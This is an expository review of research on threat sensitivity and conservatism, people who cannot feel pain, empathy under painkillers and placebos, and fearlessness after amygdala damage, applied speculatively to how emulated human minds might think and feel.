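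Bias against people from other groups may also weaken when those people are known to be safe. *COVID-19 health certification reduces outgroup bias* reports an experiment in Japan in which health certificates had this effect. The result fits a fear of infection better than a general dislike of foreigners. Emulations carry no germs, so in a world of emulations everyone would in effect hold such a certificate.

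### Threat and political conservatism

Napier and colleagues explain their results by saying that social conservatism stems partly from a need for safety. The best-known evidence for a bodily version of that idea came from Oxley, Smith and colleagues (2008), in *Political Attitudes Vary with Physiological Traits*. They telephoned randomly sampled residents of Lincoln, Nebraska, and invited those with strong political opinions to a laboratory. The 46 participants gave their views on 18 issues, including the death penalty, immigration, gay marriage and the Iraq War. About two months later, the participants looked at 33 pictures while electrodes measured changes in their skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating. Three of the pictures were threatening: a huge spider on a frightened person's face, a dazed person with a bloody face, and maggots in an open wound.

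People who favored policies that protect the group against outsiders and rule-breakers reacted more strongly to these pictures. After adjustment for age, gender, income and education, a reaction one standard deviation stronger went with 0.377 standard deviations more support for such policies. Reactions to pictures of a bunny, a bowl of fruit and a happy child showed no such connection. Supporters of the policies also tended to blink harder at sudden bursts of noise, but this difference was statistically significant only after the adjustment.

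A sample of 46 is too small for a coefficient of that size to be reliable. With so few people, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.29 to be statistically significant, so studies this small can report only large effects or no significant effect.

Bakker, Schumacher and colleagues (2020), in *Conservatives and liberals have similar physiological responses to threats*, found no connection between conservatism and physiological responses to threats in samples of 352 Americans and 81 Dutch people. Their threatening pictures, such as a gun pointing at the viewer, differed from those Oxley's team had used. They first suspected their own methods, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Replication study contradicts claim that conservatives have stronger physiological responses to threats* (2020). So they obtained the original pictures from Oxley's team, published their plan in advance and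 tested another 202 people in Philadelphia, but again found no connection. A sample of that size would almost certainly have revealed a correlation as large as the coefficient Oxley and colleagues reported.

A third team, led by the political scientist Mathias Osmundsen, ran the test in the United States and Denmark and re-analyzed the published studies. According to the British Psychological Society, the team also examined the instruments and found the skin measure very unreliable. This weakens the failed replications somewhat, because a noisy measure can hide a real correlation, but it weakens the original finding at least as much.

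Dong, Lucifora and colleagues (2025), in *Fight, Flight, or Vote Right*, reviewed 19 studies of conservatism and sensitivity to threat and counted 11 in favor of a connection. This count is generous because it gives a laboratory study of 46 people the same weight as a survey of tens of thousands. Dong and colleagues describe Osmundsen's results as mixed. Americans with stronger skin reactions held more conservative views on some scales, but Danes did not. In both countries, people who rated the pictures as more negative tended to be more socially conservative.

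Self-reported feelings could therefore be a better guide to conservatism than sweat, but that link also weakened with more data. *Yet another study disputes link between conservatism and negativity bias* (Dolan, 2024) describes a project by Bakker and two colleagues in which Americans who reported stronger reactions to unpleasant pictures were slightly more socially conservative, while Dutch participants showed no significant connection. When the researchers repeated the study online with more than 1,000 people in each country, they found no clear evidence of a connection in either.

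The kind of threat also seems to matter, so removing bodily danger would not necessarily move people to the left. Dong and colleagues describe an analysis of 60,378 survey responses from 56 countries, in which right-wing views were associated with more worry about six types of threat and left-wing views with more worry about nine. In other experiments, threats involving health care, pollution and finance increased support for liberal policies. If people favor public hospitals partly because they fear getting sick, an emulation might care less about that cause too.

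These failures do not directly refute Napier and colleagues. Conservatives and liberals could sweat equally at a picture of a spider and still draw different political conclusions from feeling unsafe. But one of the main reasons to expect safety to affect conservatives in particular was the finding that their bodies react more strongly to threats, and that finding has not held up.

### Countries with more disease

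Some populations have lived with high rates of infectious disease for centuries, long enough to affect their customs as well as their moods. In 2008 the biologists Corey Fincher and Randy Thornhill and the psychologists Damian Murray and Mark Schaller proposed what is now called the parasite-stress hypothesis. Where infections are common, it is riskier to mix with strangers, who may carry germs new to local people, and to break local rules about food or washing, some of which prevent disease. People in such places should therefore come to value conformity and loyalty to their own group, whereas curiosity and independence do less harm where infections are rare.

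To test this, the four researchers compared historical levels of disease with measures of collectivism, the tendency to put the group before the individual. Across several dozen countries, the two correlated strongly, at around 0.6 to 0.7. Measures of individualism correlated about as strongly in the opposite direction.

One objection is that countries are not independent data points. Sweden and Norway have similar climates, religions and histories, so finding that both are healthy and individualistic is little better evidence than finding it in one. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. A correlation of 0.7 across 60 independent countries would be very strong evidence, but if those countries amounted to only six independent cases, the same correlation would not be statistically significant.

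Supporters of the hypothesis reply that the pattern also appears in comparisons between whole regions of the world, and within the United States. The American data are mixed. Dong and colleagues describe a study that compared states from 1960 to 2006 and found more conservatism in those with more infectious disease, but the connection weakened over time. It was stronger among people over about 40, who may have kept attitudes they formed when disease was more common, though age differences have many other explanations.

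Collectivism might also be a response to poverty or early death in general rather than to germs. Poor countries have more disease, and people there rely more on relatives because the state provides less. Fincher and colleagues found that their correlations held after adjusting for wealth and other factors. Supporters add that disease makes countries poorer, so adjusting for wealth may remove part of the effect they are looking for. That is a fair point, but it also makes the hypothesis hard to test by comparing countries.

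In 2018 the biologist Lindell Bromham and colleagues re-examined the evidence, accounting for shared ancestry and geographical closeness. The connections between parasites and authoritarianism or democracy weakened or disappeared. Traditionalism, religiosity and collectivism still varied with parasites, but climate, biodiversity and population size, among other measures, predicted them just as well. Hot, wet places have more parasites and also more kinds of birds, so these correlations don't show that parasites make people conformist.

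In 2016, the psychologist Joshua Tybur and many collaborators surveyed 11,501 people in 30 countries to find out which part of conservatism is related to disease. If people fear infection from outsiders, disease should be associated with a preference for group hierarchies and barriers between groups. If people follow local customs because some of those customs prevent infection, disease should be associated with traditionalism instead. Countries with more parasites were more traditional but did not show a stronger preference for hierarchy. Within countries, disgust sensitivity was also more closely related to traditionalism than to a preference for hierarchy.

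Napier and colleagues found a similar division: imagined invulnerability reduced resistance to change but not acceptance of inequality. If both results are right, an emulated society might loosen its customs while its members remained as comfortable with rank as before. But 30 countries is still a small sample, and Galton's problem applies to them too.

Fear of outsiders still plays some part. *Body odour disgust sensitivity is associated with xenophobia*, a study in nine countries, asked people about refugees from an invented group called the Drashneans. People more disgusted by body odor tended to view the refugees more negatively. The researchers had proposed that this happens partly because people who are easily disgusted imagine that strangers eat and wash differently, which would mean that xenophobia involves customs as well as germs.

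### What changed during the pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic raised the danger of infection for almost everyone within weeks, and vaccines then lowered it within months. If disease makes people conservative, conservatism should have risen and then fallen.

Early surveys seemed to support that idea. Dong and colleagues describe an American study from the first months of the pandemic in which people who were more worried about infection scored higher on conservatism and on support for obedience to authority. The psychologists Robert Henderson and Simone Schnall also found in 2020 that Americans who were more worried about catching the virus judged wrongdoing more harshly, including acts of harm and unfairness as well as violations of purity. But a survey at one moment can't show that worry made anyone stricter, because conscientious people may both worry more and disapprove more.

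Following the same people over time is a better way to see whether their attitudes change along with their worry. In *Reductions in perceived COVID‐19 threat amid UK's mass public vaccination programme*, Meleady and Hodson (2022) surveyed 912 White British adults on February 22, 2021, and 738 of them again about two months later. Between the surveys, the share of participants with at least one vaccine dose rose from about 15% to 46%. The table gives the average scores.

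| Measure | February | April–May |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety about COVID-19 (0 to 100) | 57.3 | 50.8 |
| Preferred distance from an immigrant (0 to 100) | 50.0 | 46.0 |
| Comfort with close contact with immigrants (1 to 7) | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Prejudice against immigrants (1 to 5) | 2.09 | 2.13 |

People became more willing to shake an immigrant's hand or sit beside one on a bus, but they were just as likely as before to say that immigrants push themselves where they are not wanted. Avoidance tended to fall more in people whose anxiety fell more, but the correlations were weak (0.10 for distance and 0.15 for comfort). Changes in anxiety were not correlated with changes in prejudice.

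Even the decline in avoidance may have had little to do with immigrants. After a year of keeping their distance, many people were probably becoming more comfortable near anyone, and England was coming out of a lockdown during those weeks. Meleady and Hodson did not ask how comfortable people were being close to their own friends, so they could not check for this. A general change of this kind could help explain why comfort with contact rose by more than half a standard deviation while anxiety fell by only about a quarter of one.

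Participants' own vaccination made no detectable difference, contrary to what the flu study in *Immunizing against Prejudice* would suggest. Meleady and Hodson note that the comparison is unreliable, since Britain vaccinated its most vulnerable people first, and some people refused the vaccine because they weren't afraid of the virus. People may also have felt safer because those around them were protected.

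The British data also show that politics can reverse a simple relationship between threat and conservatism. In February, conservatives were more prejudiced against immigrants but less worried about COVID-19. As Meleady and Hodson point out, attitudes to the pandemic had themselves become political. People took their view of the danger partly from their party. An emulated society could divide in the same way over whether backups are safe.

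Other longitudinal studies do not show a general shift to the right. Dong and colleagues describe an analysis of representative samples from the Netherlands and the United States that found no systematic connection between conservatism and the threats of COVID-19, immigration, unemployment and violent crime. Even the worst pandemic in a century does not seem to have changed most people's politics much.

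### Imagining safety and living in it

The decline in physical avoidance is the most credible of these effects, since it appeared in the same people on two different measures, though its cause remains uncertain. It is also the least surprising, because keeping away from others is a direct way to avoid infection. It is much more doubtful that safety changes what people value. An emulation would probably become comfortable with close contact well before its views on immigration or marriage changed.

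The participants in Napier and colleagues' experiments knew there was no genie. Their bodies, homes, families and bank accounts were as vulnerable as before. An emulation would have much better reason to believe in its safety, and would have years to test it. Its learned fears could weaken through thousands of harmless encounters, which people cannot get from imagining a story. In this respect, the experiments may underestimate the effect of real invulnerability.

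They may also overestimate it, because a sudden contrast attracts attention. Someone who has just imagined bullets bouncing off their chest is probably still thinking about safety when they answer the questionnaire. After ten years without injury, an emulation might think about invulnerability no more often than most people in rich countries think about being safe from cholera.

People's standards can also shift as a problem becomes rarer. In 2018 the psychologist David Levari and colleagues asked people to pick out threatening faces from a series. When the researchers gradually showed fewer threatening faces, people began to classify faces they had previously considered neutral as threatening. The same happened when people judged whether proposals for scientific studies were unethical. Emulations that no longer faced bodily danger might likewise become alarmed at smaller things, such as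 an hour of lost memories or a rude message.

Attitudes can also change because new generations replace old ones. If people over 40 keep views they formed when infections were more common, a country's politics may respond to better health mainly as those people die. A society of emulations might have few children and few deaths, so its members could keep the attitudes they formed in their original childhoods for centuries.

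The experiments removed one danger and left the rest of life unchanged, but an emulation would also face new dangers. Dong and colleagues describe a randomized experiment in which Americans who encountered information about the economic threat from COVID-19 became more xenophobic, especially if the pandemic had hurt them financially. An emulation that feared it couldn't pay for its computing might resent newcomers who competed for the same work, even though they couldn't make it sick.

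## People who feel no pain

The people who imagined being invulnerable still had ordinary bodies and ordinary pain. A few people have never felt pain, but their bodies can still be injured, and they get injured more often than most. An emulation could be in the opposite position, with pain but no injuries. People who feel no pain show how much a vulnerable body depends on pain. Studying them can also test whether someone who has never been in pain can care about the pain of others.

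### Detecting damage, feeling pain and minding it

Pain usually starts with nociception, the nervous system's detection of damage or of something about to cause it. When someone touches a hot pan, nerve endings called nociceptors send signals to the spinal cord. The signals then travel to the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and on to the cortex. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* (Bergeron, Obaid and colleagues, 2021) reports that electrodes in patients' brains pick up the cortex's first response about a fifth of a second after a painful laser pulse. Part of that response comes from the posterior insula, the back of a fold of cortex hidden in the side of the brain.

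The sensation of pain has a location, a strength and a quality, such as burning or stabbing. The unpleasantness of pain is how much it bothers the person. Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015), in *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, explained the difference to their patient by comparing pain to a radio. The strength of a pain is like the volume, and its unpleasantness is like how disturbing the sound is. The two usually rise together, but one listener can enjoy loud music that another finds very unpleasant at the same volume.

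Nociception can occur without pain, as it does during surgery under general anesthetic. Pain can also occur without nociception. Bergeron and colleagues describe a patient whose seizures began in a small malformation in the right posterior insula. Each seizure caused an intense burning feeling over the left half of the body, although nothing was touching it, and the attacks stopped after doctors destroyed the malformation. *Tension type headache as unique pain* (2009) describes a patient born unable to feel pain, whose only experience of it was a headache after a bereavement.

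Nociceptors lie outside the brain, so a brain scan would not copy them. If designers left them out of an avatar, the emulation could fall down a flight of stairs without feeling pain. But it might still get headaches, because it would keep the brain circuits that produce pain.

People with pain asymbolia feel pain but do not seem to mind it. In 1928 Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a woman who could tell sharp objects from dull ones but hardly reacted when she was pricked, pinched or hit with something hard. Bergeron and colleagues count only about 30 reported cases. *Asymbolia for pain* (Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda, 1988) describes six of these patients, five of whom had had strokes. The six did not pull away from painful stimuli anywhere on the body. They also ignored threatening gestures, and five of them ignored spoken threats. They seemed unconcerned about their lack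 of response and unable to learn to protect themselves.

A spoken threat causes no pain, so these patients had probably lost more than the unpleasantness of pain. *Pain suffering and the self* (Gerrans, 2024) contrasts two explanations. One is that the sensation no longer triggers distress. The other, proposed by the philosopher Colin Klein, is that the pain no longer feels like the person's own. Some patients with depersonalization, a condition in which people feel detached from themselves, say that their pain feels like somebody else's, which fits Klein's account. If Klein is right, an emulation that thought of its avatar as a rented vehicle might feel pain in it without caring much, though nobody knows whether a belief alone could have that effect.

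It is less clear which part of the brain makes pain unpleasant. All six of Berthier and colleagues' patients with asymbolia had damage to the insula. Recent reviews such as *Pain Perception and Modulation* assign the strength and location of pain mainly to the posterior insula and its emotional side to the anterior insula. But Feinstein and colleagues studied a man called Roger, in whom a viral infection had destroyed 90% of the insula, 99% of the anterior cingulate cortex (another region that responds strongly to pain) and the whole amygdala on both sides. Asked to hold his hand in ice-cold water for as long as he could, he lasted 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men, and rated the experience as extremely unpleasant. Feinstein and colleagues also point out that nobody had replicated the finding of asymbolia after insula damage. Designers of emulated minds who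 deleted these regions to remove suffering might therefore leave it intact or make it worse.

People can also keep their protective reflexes when pain no longer distresses them. Gerrans describes people who had a lobotomy as a last resort for chronic pain. They said the pain was as strong as before but no longer troubled them, yet their automatic reactions to painful stimuli were normal or even exaggerated. An emulation without the unpleasantness of pain might still pull its hand from a flame, because the movement is a fixed response.

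### Injuries and early deaths

People with congenital insensitivity to pain have never felt physical pain from an injury. Schon, Parker and Woods know of fewer than 30 cases in the United Kingdom (*Congenital Insensitivity to Pain Overview*, 2018). That is roughly one in two million people, though they round the estimate to one in a million.

*An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (Cox, Reimann et al., 2006) traced one form of the condition to a single gene. The research began with a boy in northern Pakistan who performed in the street by putting knives through his arms and walking on burning coals. He died before turning fourteen, after jumping off the roof of a house. Cox and colleagues then found six children from three related families who had also never felt pain. All six had mutations in *SCN9A*, the gene for a sodium channel that nociceptors probably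 need in order to fire. In laboratory cells, the mutated channels carried almost no current.

The children could feel touch, warmth, cold, pressure and tickling. They had all bitten their lips or tongues badly in their first four years, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. Most had broken bones or bone infections that nobody noticed until later, because the children limped without complaint or stopped using a limb. The older ones had worked out which events ought to hurt, and acted as if they were in pain after a football tackle.

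People who feel no pain can still know about it, but that knowledge does not always keep them safe. Pain normally makes people pull away from harm, rest an injury while it heals, and learn what to avoid. Someone who feels no pain has to do all of this by reasoning, which is hard for a small child. Macmillan's *The Stuff of Superheroes*, an excerpt from a neurologist's book, describes a man called Paul who has never felt pain. As a child, he once broke his own fingers in front of his parents because they wouldn't let him have a snack before dinner.

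Schon and colleagues list lasting damage such as corneas scarred by scratches and joints deformed by repeated injuries. Dentists sometimes file down or remove children's teeth to stop them from biting themselves. After a fracture, doctors have to assume that the bone may not heal and keep taking X-rays until it looks normal. People with *SCN9A* mutations often have no sense of smell either, so they may not notice rotten food and lack one of the main triggers of disgust.

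It is uncertain how many people die early from the lack of pain itself. According to The Scientist's *Life without Pain*, people who cannot feel pain "rarely make it past age 25", but its main example is a boy with a different mutation, one that prevents nociceptors from developing. Schon and colleagues explain that people with that form usually cannot sweat and can die from overheating. They are also prone to serious infections, so some of them would presumably die early even if they could feel pain. Cox and colleagues knew of no increase in early deaths in the families with *SCN9A* mutations, but the children they examined were between 4 and 14 years old, and three families are too few to measure a death rate.

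An emulation with a robot body would still need some way of noticing damage. If its body could not break, losing pain would not lead to injuries like these children's. But it would face new dangers that cause no pain, such as a thief copying a file or a backup failing. An emulation would have to protect itself from these by reasoning alone, as the children had to protect their tongues.

### Jo Cameron

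Jo Cameron was 66 when doctors at a hospital in Inverness, Scotland, realized that she hardly felt pain. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes her case without naming her. Surgeons had removed a bone at the base of her thumb, usually a painful operation. She rated her pain at 0 out of 10 until she went home the next day, and her only painkiller after the operation was one dose of paracetamol (acetaminophen). After a hip replacement the year before, she had rated her pain at 0 every time but once, when she rated it 1.

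She had cut and burned herself many times without feeling it, and often noticed a burn only when she smelled her own flesh. Scotch bonnet chillies, which most people find agonizingly hot, gave her a "pleasant glow". At 70 she scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression. She said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. She also had long-standing memory lapses, such as losing a word mid-sentence or forgetting where she had put her keys.

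The probable cause is anandamide, a substance made by the body that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. An enzyme called FAAH normally breaks it down, but Cameron inherited two genetic variants that leave her with less working FAAH. One is common, and about 45% of people would carry at least one copy at the frequency Habib and colleagues give. The other is a rare deletion of about 8,000 letters of DNA that removes the beginning of a neighboring gene, *FAAH-OUT*.

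*FAAH-OUT* does not code for a protein, and researchers overlooked it for years. In *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023) found that it helps keep the *FAAH* gene switched on. The missing DNA contains an enhancer, a stretch that increases *FAAH* activity. Cells also normally copy *FAAH-OUT* into RNA, and when they make less of this RNA, they attach chemical tags to the starting region of *FAAH* that shut the gene down. When Mikaeili and colleagues made the same deletion in one of the two copies of the chromosome in human kidney cells, the cells produced about half as much *FAAH* RNA.

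Cameron's blood contained 70% more anandamide than that of four other people, and about three times as much of two related substances that FAAH also breaks down. Her relatives' sensitivity to pain is also consistent with the explanation. Her son, who has the deletion but not the common variant, is partly insensitive to pain. Her mother and daughter do not have the deletion and feel pain normally. However, drugs that block FAAH have so far failed as painkillers in human trials. Perhaps the change has to be present from birth, or one of the other substances matters more than anandamide.

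Cameron's lack of pain is only one possible explanation for her calm. FAAH is active both in the brain, including the amygdala, and in the nerve cells that carry pain signals, so the mutation may have reduced her anxiety and her pain separately. Her calm might also reduce her pain, or she might have a cheerful temperament unrelated to either variant. She has had both traits all her life, so her case cannot show whether one caused the other.

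Other evidence makes it more likely that Cameron's painlessness and calm are separate effects. Habib and colleagues cite research in which people and mice with the common variant behaved less anxiously and lost learned fears more easily, although they could still feel pain. Measuring anxiety in people with *SCN9A* mutations would also help, because their loss of pain probably begins in the nerves outside the brain. If they worried as much as other people, painlessness alone could not explain Cameron's calm.

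Designers could remove pain from injuries by giving an avatar no nociceptors. If painlessness and calm are separate effects, this would not make the emulation calmer. To make it like Cameron, they would have to change its brain chemistry, which might give it her memory lapses as well as her good mood. But the change might also help it get over fears it no longer needed, such as a fear of dogs learned in childhood.

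### Judging pain that one has never felt

One popular theory holds that people understand someone else's pain by simulating it with the brain circuits for their own. If this required having felt pain, people with congenital insensitivity to pain would struggle to understand other people's pain. Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006) tested this in *Is pain the price of empathy?* with patients who had never felt pain from an injury. Twelve patients and a larger comparison group rated how much various situations would hurt someone else, from a mosquito bite to having a tooth drilled without a painkiller (details in Neurocritic's *Misery and Empathy*, 2006). The patients' ratings were no different from the comparison group's, and the patients were about as likely to see pain in people's facial expressions.

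The patients differed from the comparison group when they watched videos of accidents, such as a skateboarder landing on his back or a gymnast falling from the high bar. The clips did not show the victims' faces or include any cries. The patients thought the accidents were less painful and found the clips less upsetting. Their ratings also varied more from person to person.

Practice may partly explain this. Someone who reads the words "without a painkiller" knows that something will hurt. Someone watching a fall has to judge how hard the person landed and on which part of the body, and most people can draw on their own painful falls. The patients had fallen too, but they couldn't use pain to judge which falls were bad.

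Empathy seemed to help patients judge pain they had never felt themselves. Those who scored higher on a questionnaire about sharing other people's emotions gave higher pain ratings, both for the accidents and for the facial expressions. The comparison group showed no such relationship. Danziger and colleagues tested only 12 patients, so the real relationship could be much weaker than the one they found. Still, it would explain why some people with the condition struggle to respond to other people's pain. Paul, the man who broke his fingers as a child, says he finds it hard to show empathy to someone in pain.

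In 2009 Danziger and two colleagues scanned the brains of 13 patients with congenital insensitivity to pain and 13 healthy people as they watched body parts being injured and faces in pain. Jarrett (2009), in *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain*, reports that the insula and part of the cingulate cortex became active in both groups. Researchers had often taken activity in these regions as a sign that observers were reliving their own pain, but the patients had no pain of their own to relive. Danziger's team suggested that the regions respond to the emotional importance of what people see. The regions are also active during grief and social rejection, which the patients do experience.

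Stronger responses in the insula and cingulate cortex went with more physical arousal in healthy people but not in the patients. Higher empathy scores went with more activity in regions involved in taking another person's perspective, but only in the patients. The patients may have reached a similar understanding by thinking about how the other person must feel instead of wincing along with them. Each group had only 13 people, so this interpretation is plausible but not a firm result.

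More pain does not reliably produce more compassion either. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* cites research linking chronic pain to weaker activity in brain networks involved in empathy.

### Painkillers, placebos and hypnosis

People who have never felt pain have had their whole lives to find other ways of understanding it. An emulation of an ordinary adult would lose its pain suddenly, after decades of feeling it. Experiments that briefly reduce pain in healthy people come closer to that situation.

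*Acetaminophen study yields new insights into neurobiological underpinnings of empathy* describes a 2016 experiment in which students took either 1,000 milligrams of acetaminophen or a placebo, without knowing which, and then heard short blasts of loud noise. Those who had taken the drug found the noise less unpleasant, thought it would bother another student less, and felt less concern for someone who had to listen to it. But the drug may dull emotion in general rather than pain in particular, since Mischkowski, Crocker and Way (2019), in *A Social Analgesic?*, found that it also made people share less in the good feelings of others.

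In experiments published in 2015, Markus Rütgen and colleagues at the University of Vienna gave people a placebo pill, which avoids the side effects of a real drug, and convinced them that it was a strong painkiller. Electric shocks then hurt them less, and they also reacted less to shocks that another person seemed to receive. The same laboratory later had mixed results, as the table shows.

| Treatment | Own pain or discomfort | How bad it seemed for the other person | Own distress at seeing or imagining it |
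|---|---|---|---|
| Acetaminophen, 2016 | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Placebo pill, 2015 | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Placebo pill, 2022 | Lower | No clear change | No clear change |
| Naltrexone, 2026 | Lower for shocks, unchanged for cold water | No clear change | Lower |

*Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person's Pain* (Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues, 2022) reports the most informative experiment, because it measured helping as well as feelings. The researchers published their plan in advance and tested 90 students, half of whom received the placebo. On each of 75 trials, the students believed that a person in another room was about to get six painful shocks. They could spare that person between one and five of the shocks by squeezing a handle hard. Nobody in the other room actually received shocks during this task.

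The placebo reduced the students' own pain, but it had no significant effect on how they rated the other person's pain or their own distress at it. The effects on these ratings were between 0.04 and 0.15 standard deviations, whereas a similar earlier experiment found effects between 0.44 and 0.76. With 45 people in each group, the experiment had only about an even chance of detecting an effect of 0.44, so it does not rule out a moderate effect, though it makes the larger estimates doubtful.

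The students who took the placebo helped a little less. They were less willing to squeeze the handle when it would spare the other person only one shock, but no less willing when it would spare more. When they did help, they used about 2% less force. The pill had no detectable effect on how hard they squeezed to win money for themselves, so they were probably not just tired. However, the difference in willingness appeared at only one of five levels of helping, and Hartmann and colleagues had not predicted it there.

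If people simulate the pain of others in detail, numbing one part of their body might make them respond less to other people's injuries to that part than to injuries elsewhere. Hartmann, Riva and colleagues (2021) found no such effect in *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain*. Any overlap between one's own pain and sympathy for others is therefore more likely to involve the unpleasantness of pain than the sensation itself.

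Telling people that they have taken a painkiller may also make them expect to care less about other people's pain. To avoid this, Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026), in *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, gave 35 people naltrexone, a drug that blocks the body's natural opioids, and told them that the pill would improve their brain scans. The researchers expected the drug to increase both pain and empathy. Instead, people rated their own shocks as less painful and felt less distress at another person's, though their estimates of how much the shocks hurt that person did not clearly change. Their own pain and their distress for the other person did change in the same direction, but the result was the opposite of the prediction and came from a small group, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Braunstein and colleagues say that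 other laboratories have yet to replicate the earlier placebo findings too.

Braboszcz, Brandao-Farinelli and Vuilleumier (2017), in *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others*, used hypnosis to make people's right hands less sensitive. On average, the heat had to be 1.3 degrees higher before they called it painful. In the 17 people with usable scans, pictures of injured hands produced less activity in the insula and amygdala under hypnosis than without it. Their responses to other unusual pictures did not weaken, so they were not simply drowsy. However, the 2009 scans of people with congenital insensitivity show that activity in the insula does not depend on having felt pain. A weaker response in a scanner also does not mean that someone would be less likely to help.

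### An emulation that remembers pain and one that never felt it

An emulation of a woman who broke her arm at nine and gave birth at thirty might wake in an avatar without nociceptors and never feel an injury again. She would still remember pain and still have the circuits that made her wince when other people got hurt. The students in the placebo experiments also remembered pain, and reducing their pain for an hour changed their behavior only slightly, if at all. Her compassion would probably be much the same in her first weeks as an emulation.

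Those experiments cannot show what would happen after a century without pain. But even people who have never felt an injury know what hurts others and can read pain in a face, so it would be surprising if she lost those abilities merely because her memories had faded. She might become worse at judging how much an accident hurts when the victim makes no sound, and less willing to go to trouble over someone else's minor aches. People with congenital insensitivity grow up among others who cry, limp and complain, and presumably learn about pain from them. She would have few such reminders in a society where nobody felt bodily pain.

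An emulation that had never felt pain could come from a scan of someone with congenital insensitivity to pain, or from a mind that grew up in a simulated body without nociceptors. It would have no memory of pain, so it would depend more on its general capacity for empathy. It might do well on a medical helpline, where callers explain what happened and how much it hurts, but underestimate the injuries of an unconscious person on a security camera. Danziger and colleagues' patients varied more than ordinary people in how they judged others' pain, so the choice of whom to scan would matter a great deal. If a company ran a thousand copies of a patient who lacked empathy, all of them would start out with the same tendency to underestimate injuries, and asking a second copy would not correct the error.

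## People with damage to the amygdala

People with damage to the amygdala, which helps detect threats, can feel pain but may not fear what is about to cause it. Roger, who found ice water so unpleasant, had lost the amygdala on both sides of his brain. Unlike an unedited emulation, these patients still face bodily dangers but have lost part of the circuit that responds to them. Their choices about money and other people give some idea of what else might disappear with that part of the circuit.

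### From seeing a snake to jumping back

When a hiker sees a snake on the path, the visual areas of the brain identify it and signal the basolateral amygdala, which connects sights and sounds with past harm or reward. If the basolateral amygdala connects the snake with danger, it activates the central part of the amygdala, which signals the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Those regions speed up the heart, trigger the release of adrenaline and make the hiker freeze or jump back. The basolateral amygdala also signals regions that compare possible actions, including the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain. The hiker may then decide to take another path.

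Much of this account comes from studies of rodents. If a mild shock to the feet repeatedly follows a tone, a rat starts to freeze at the tone alone. Nautilus' *How Your Brain Decides What Matters* (2026) explains that this learned response disappears after damage to the amygdala.

The cleanest evidence in people comes from Urbach-Wiethe disease, which has fewer than 150 known cases according to Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf's *How does our brain regulate generosity?* Patients inherit two faulty copies of the gene for ECM1, a protein in the skin's connective tissue. Their skin becomes papery, their voices are hoarse, and calcium deposits often destroy part of the amygdala on both sides. The deposits seem to build up over time. Staniloiu and Markowitsch (2023), in *How can key findings from patients with Urbach-Wiethe Disease (UWD) support the*, describe a 19-year-old patient with no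 significant calcification and note that calcification is especially common in older patients. The rest of the brain may therefore have years to adapt, which it would not have if a designer deleted the amygdala from an emulation all at once.

The damage also differs between patients. *Acceleration of inferred neural responses to oddball targets in an individual with* reports that one of a pair of identical twins in Germany has a completely destroyed basolateral amygdala, with only small parts of the rest of the amygdala spared. In a group of patients in South Africa, the deposits are confined to the basolateral part.

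### Trying to frighten SM

The most famous patient is an American woman known as SM. *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues, 2011) reports a study of her at age 44. The disease had damaged her amygdala on both sides, but her intelligence, memory and language were normal. Earlier tests had shown that she hardly learned to fear a signal that predicted something unpleasant.

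The researchers first took her to an exotic pet store. She had told them for years that she hated snakes and spiders and tried to avoid them. But in the store, she held a snake for more than three minutes, touched its flicking tongue and never rated her fear above 2 out of 10. She asked 15 times whether she could touch one of the larger snakes, although an employee kept telling her they could bite. Someone also had to stop her from touching a tarantula. She explained that she was overcome with "curiosity."

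At Halloween, researchers took SM through a haunted house with five women she had never met. SM led the way, laughed at the actors dressed as monsters and scared one actor with a poke to the head. The other women screamed. SM rated her fear at 0 throughout, though she said she was excited, as she would be on a roller coaster.

Ten clips from frightening films produced little or no fear either, though she laughed at funny clips and shouted in revulsion at disgusting ones. She remarked that most people would find the frightening clips scary, so she understood what fear was even though she didn't feel it.

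To study her emotions in daily life, the researchers gave her a handheld computer that asked her at random times to rate 50 words for emotions. Over three months she completed 156 sets of ratings. She consistently gave the lowest possible rating to only six words: "afraid", "scared", "fearful", "nervous", "guilty" and "ashamed". Feinstein and colleagues concluded that her deficit was largely specific to fear, but her ratings of "guilty" and "ashamed" leave open that it may have extended to emotions that matter for morality. They collected no comparison ratings from healthy people, who may also report little guilt in daily life.

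Her lack of fear has probably put her in danger. People have held her up at knifepoint and at gunpoint, and she almost died in an act of domestic violence. She remembers being upset and angry, but not afraid. Some of this danger comes from living in a poor area with a lot of crime, but Feinstein and colleagues also attribute it to her difficulty in noticing threats and learning to avoid dangerous situations. She could tell them that a tarantula was dangerous, but she reached for it anyway.

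The researchers explain her behavior as a lost connection between the brain areas that recognize a snake and the brainstem and hypothalamus, which produce the bodily reactions of fear. In their view, the areas on both sides still work. A weakness of the study is that they relied on her behavior and her own ratings, and did not measure her pulse or sweating during the outings.

### Panic without an amygdala

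If SM's problem is a broken link between the senses and the brainstem, she should still become afraid when an alarm reaches the brainstem from inside the body. Feinstein and colleagues had predicted this for alarms such as the pain of a heart attack. Carbon dioxide, which builds up in the blood during suffocation, looked like an exception because experiments in mice had shown that the amygdala itself detects it and produces fear. The researchers therefore expected patients without an amygdala to stay calm when exposed to it.

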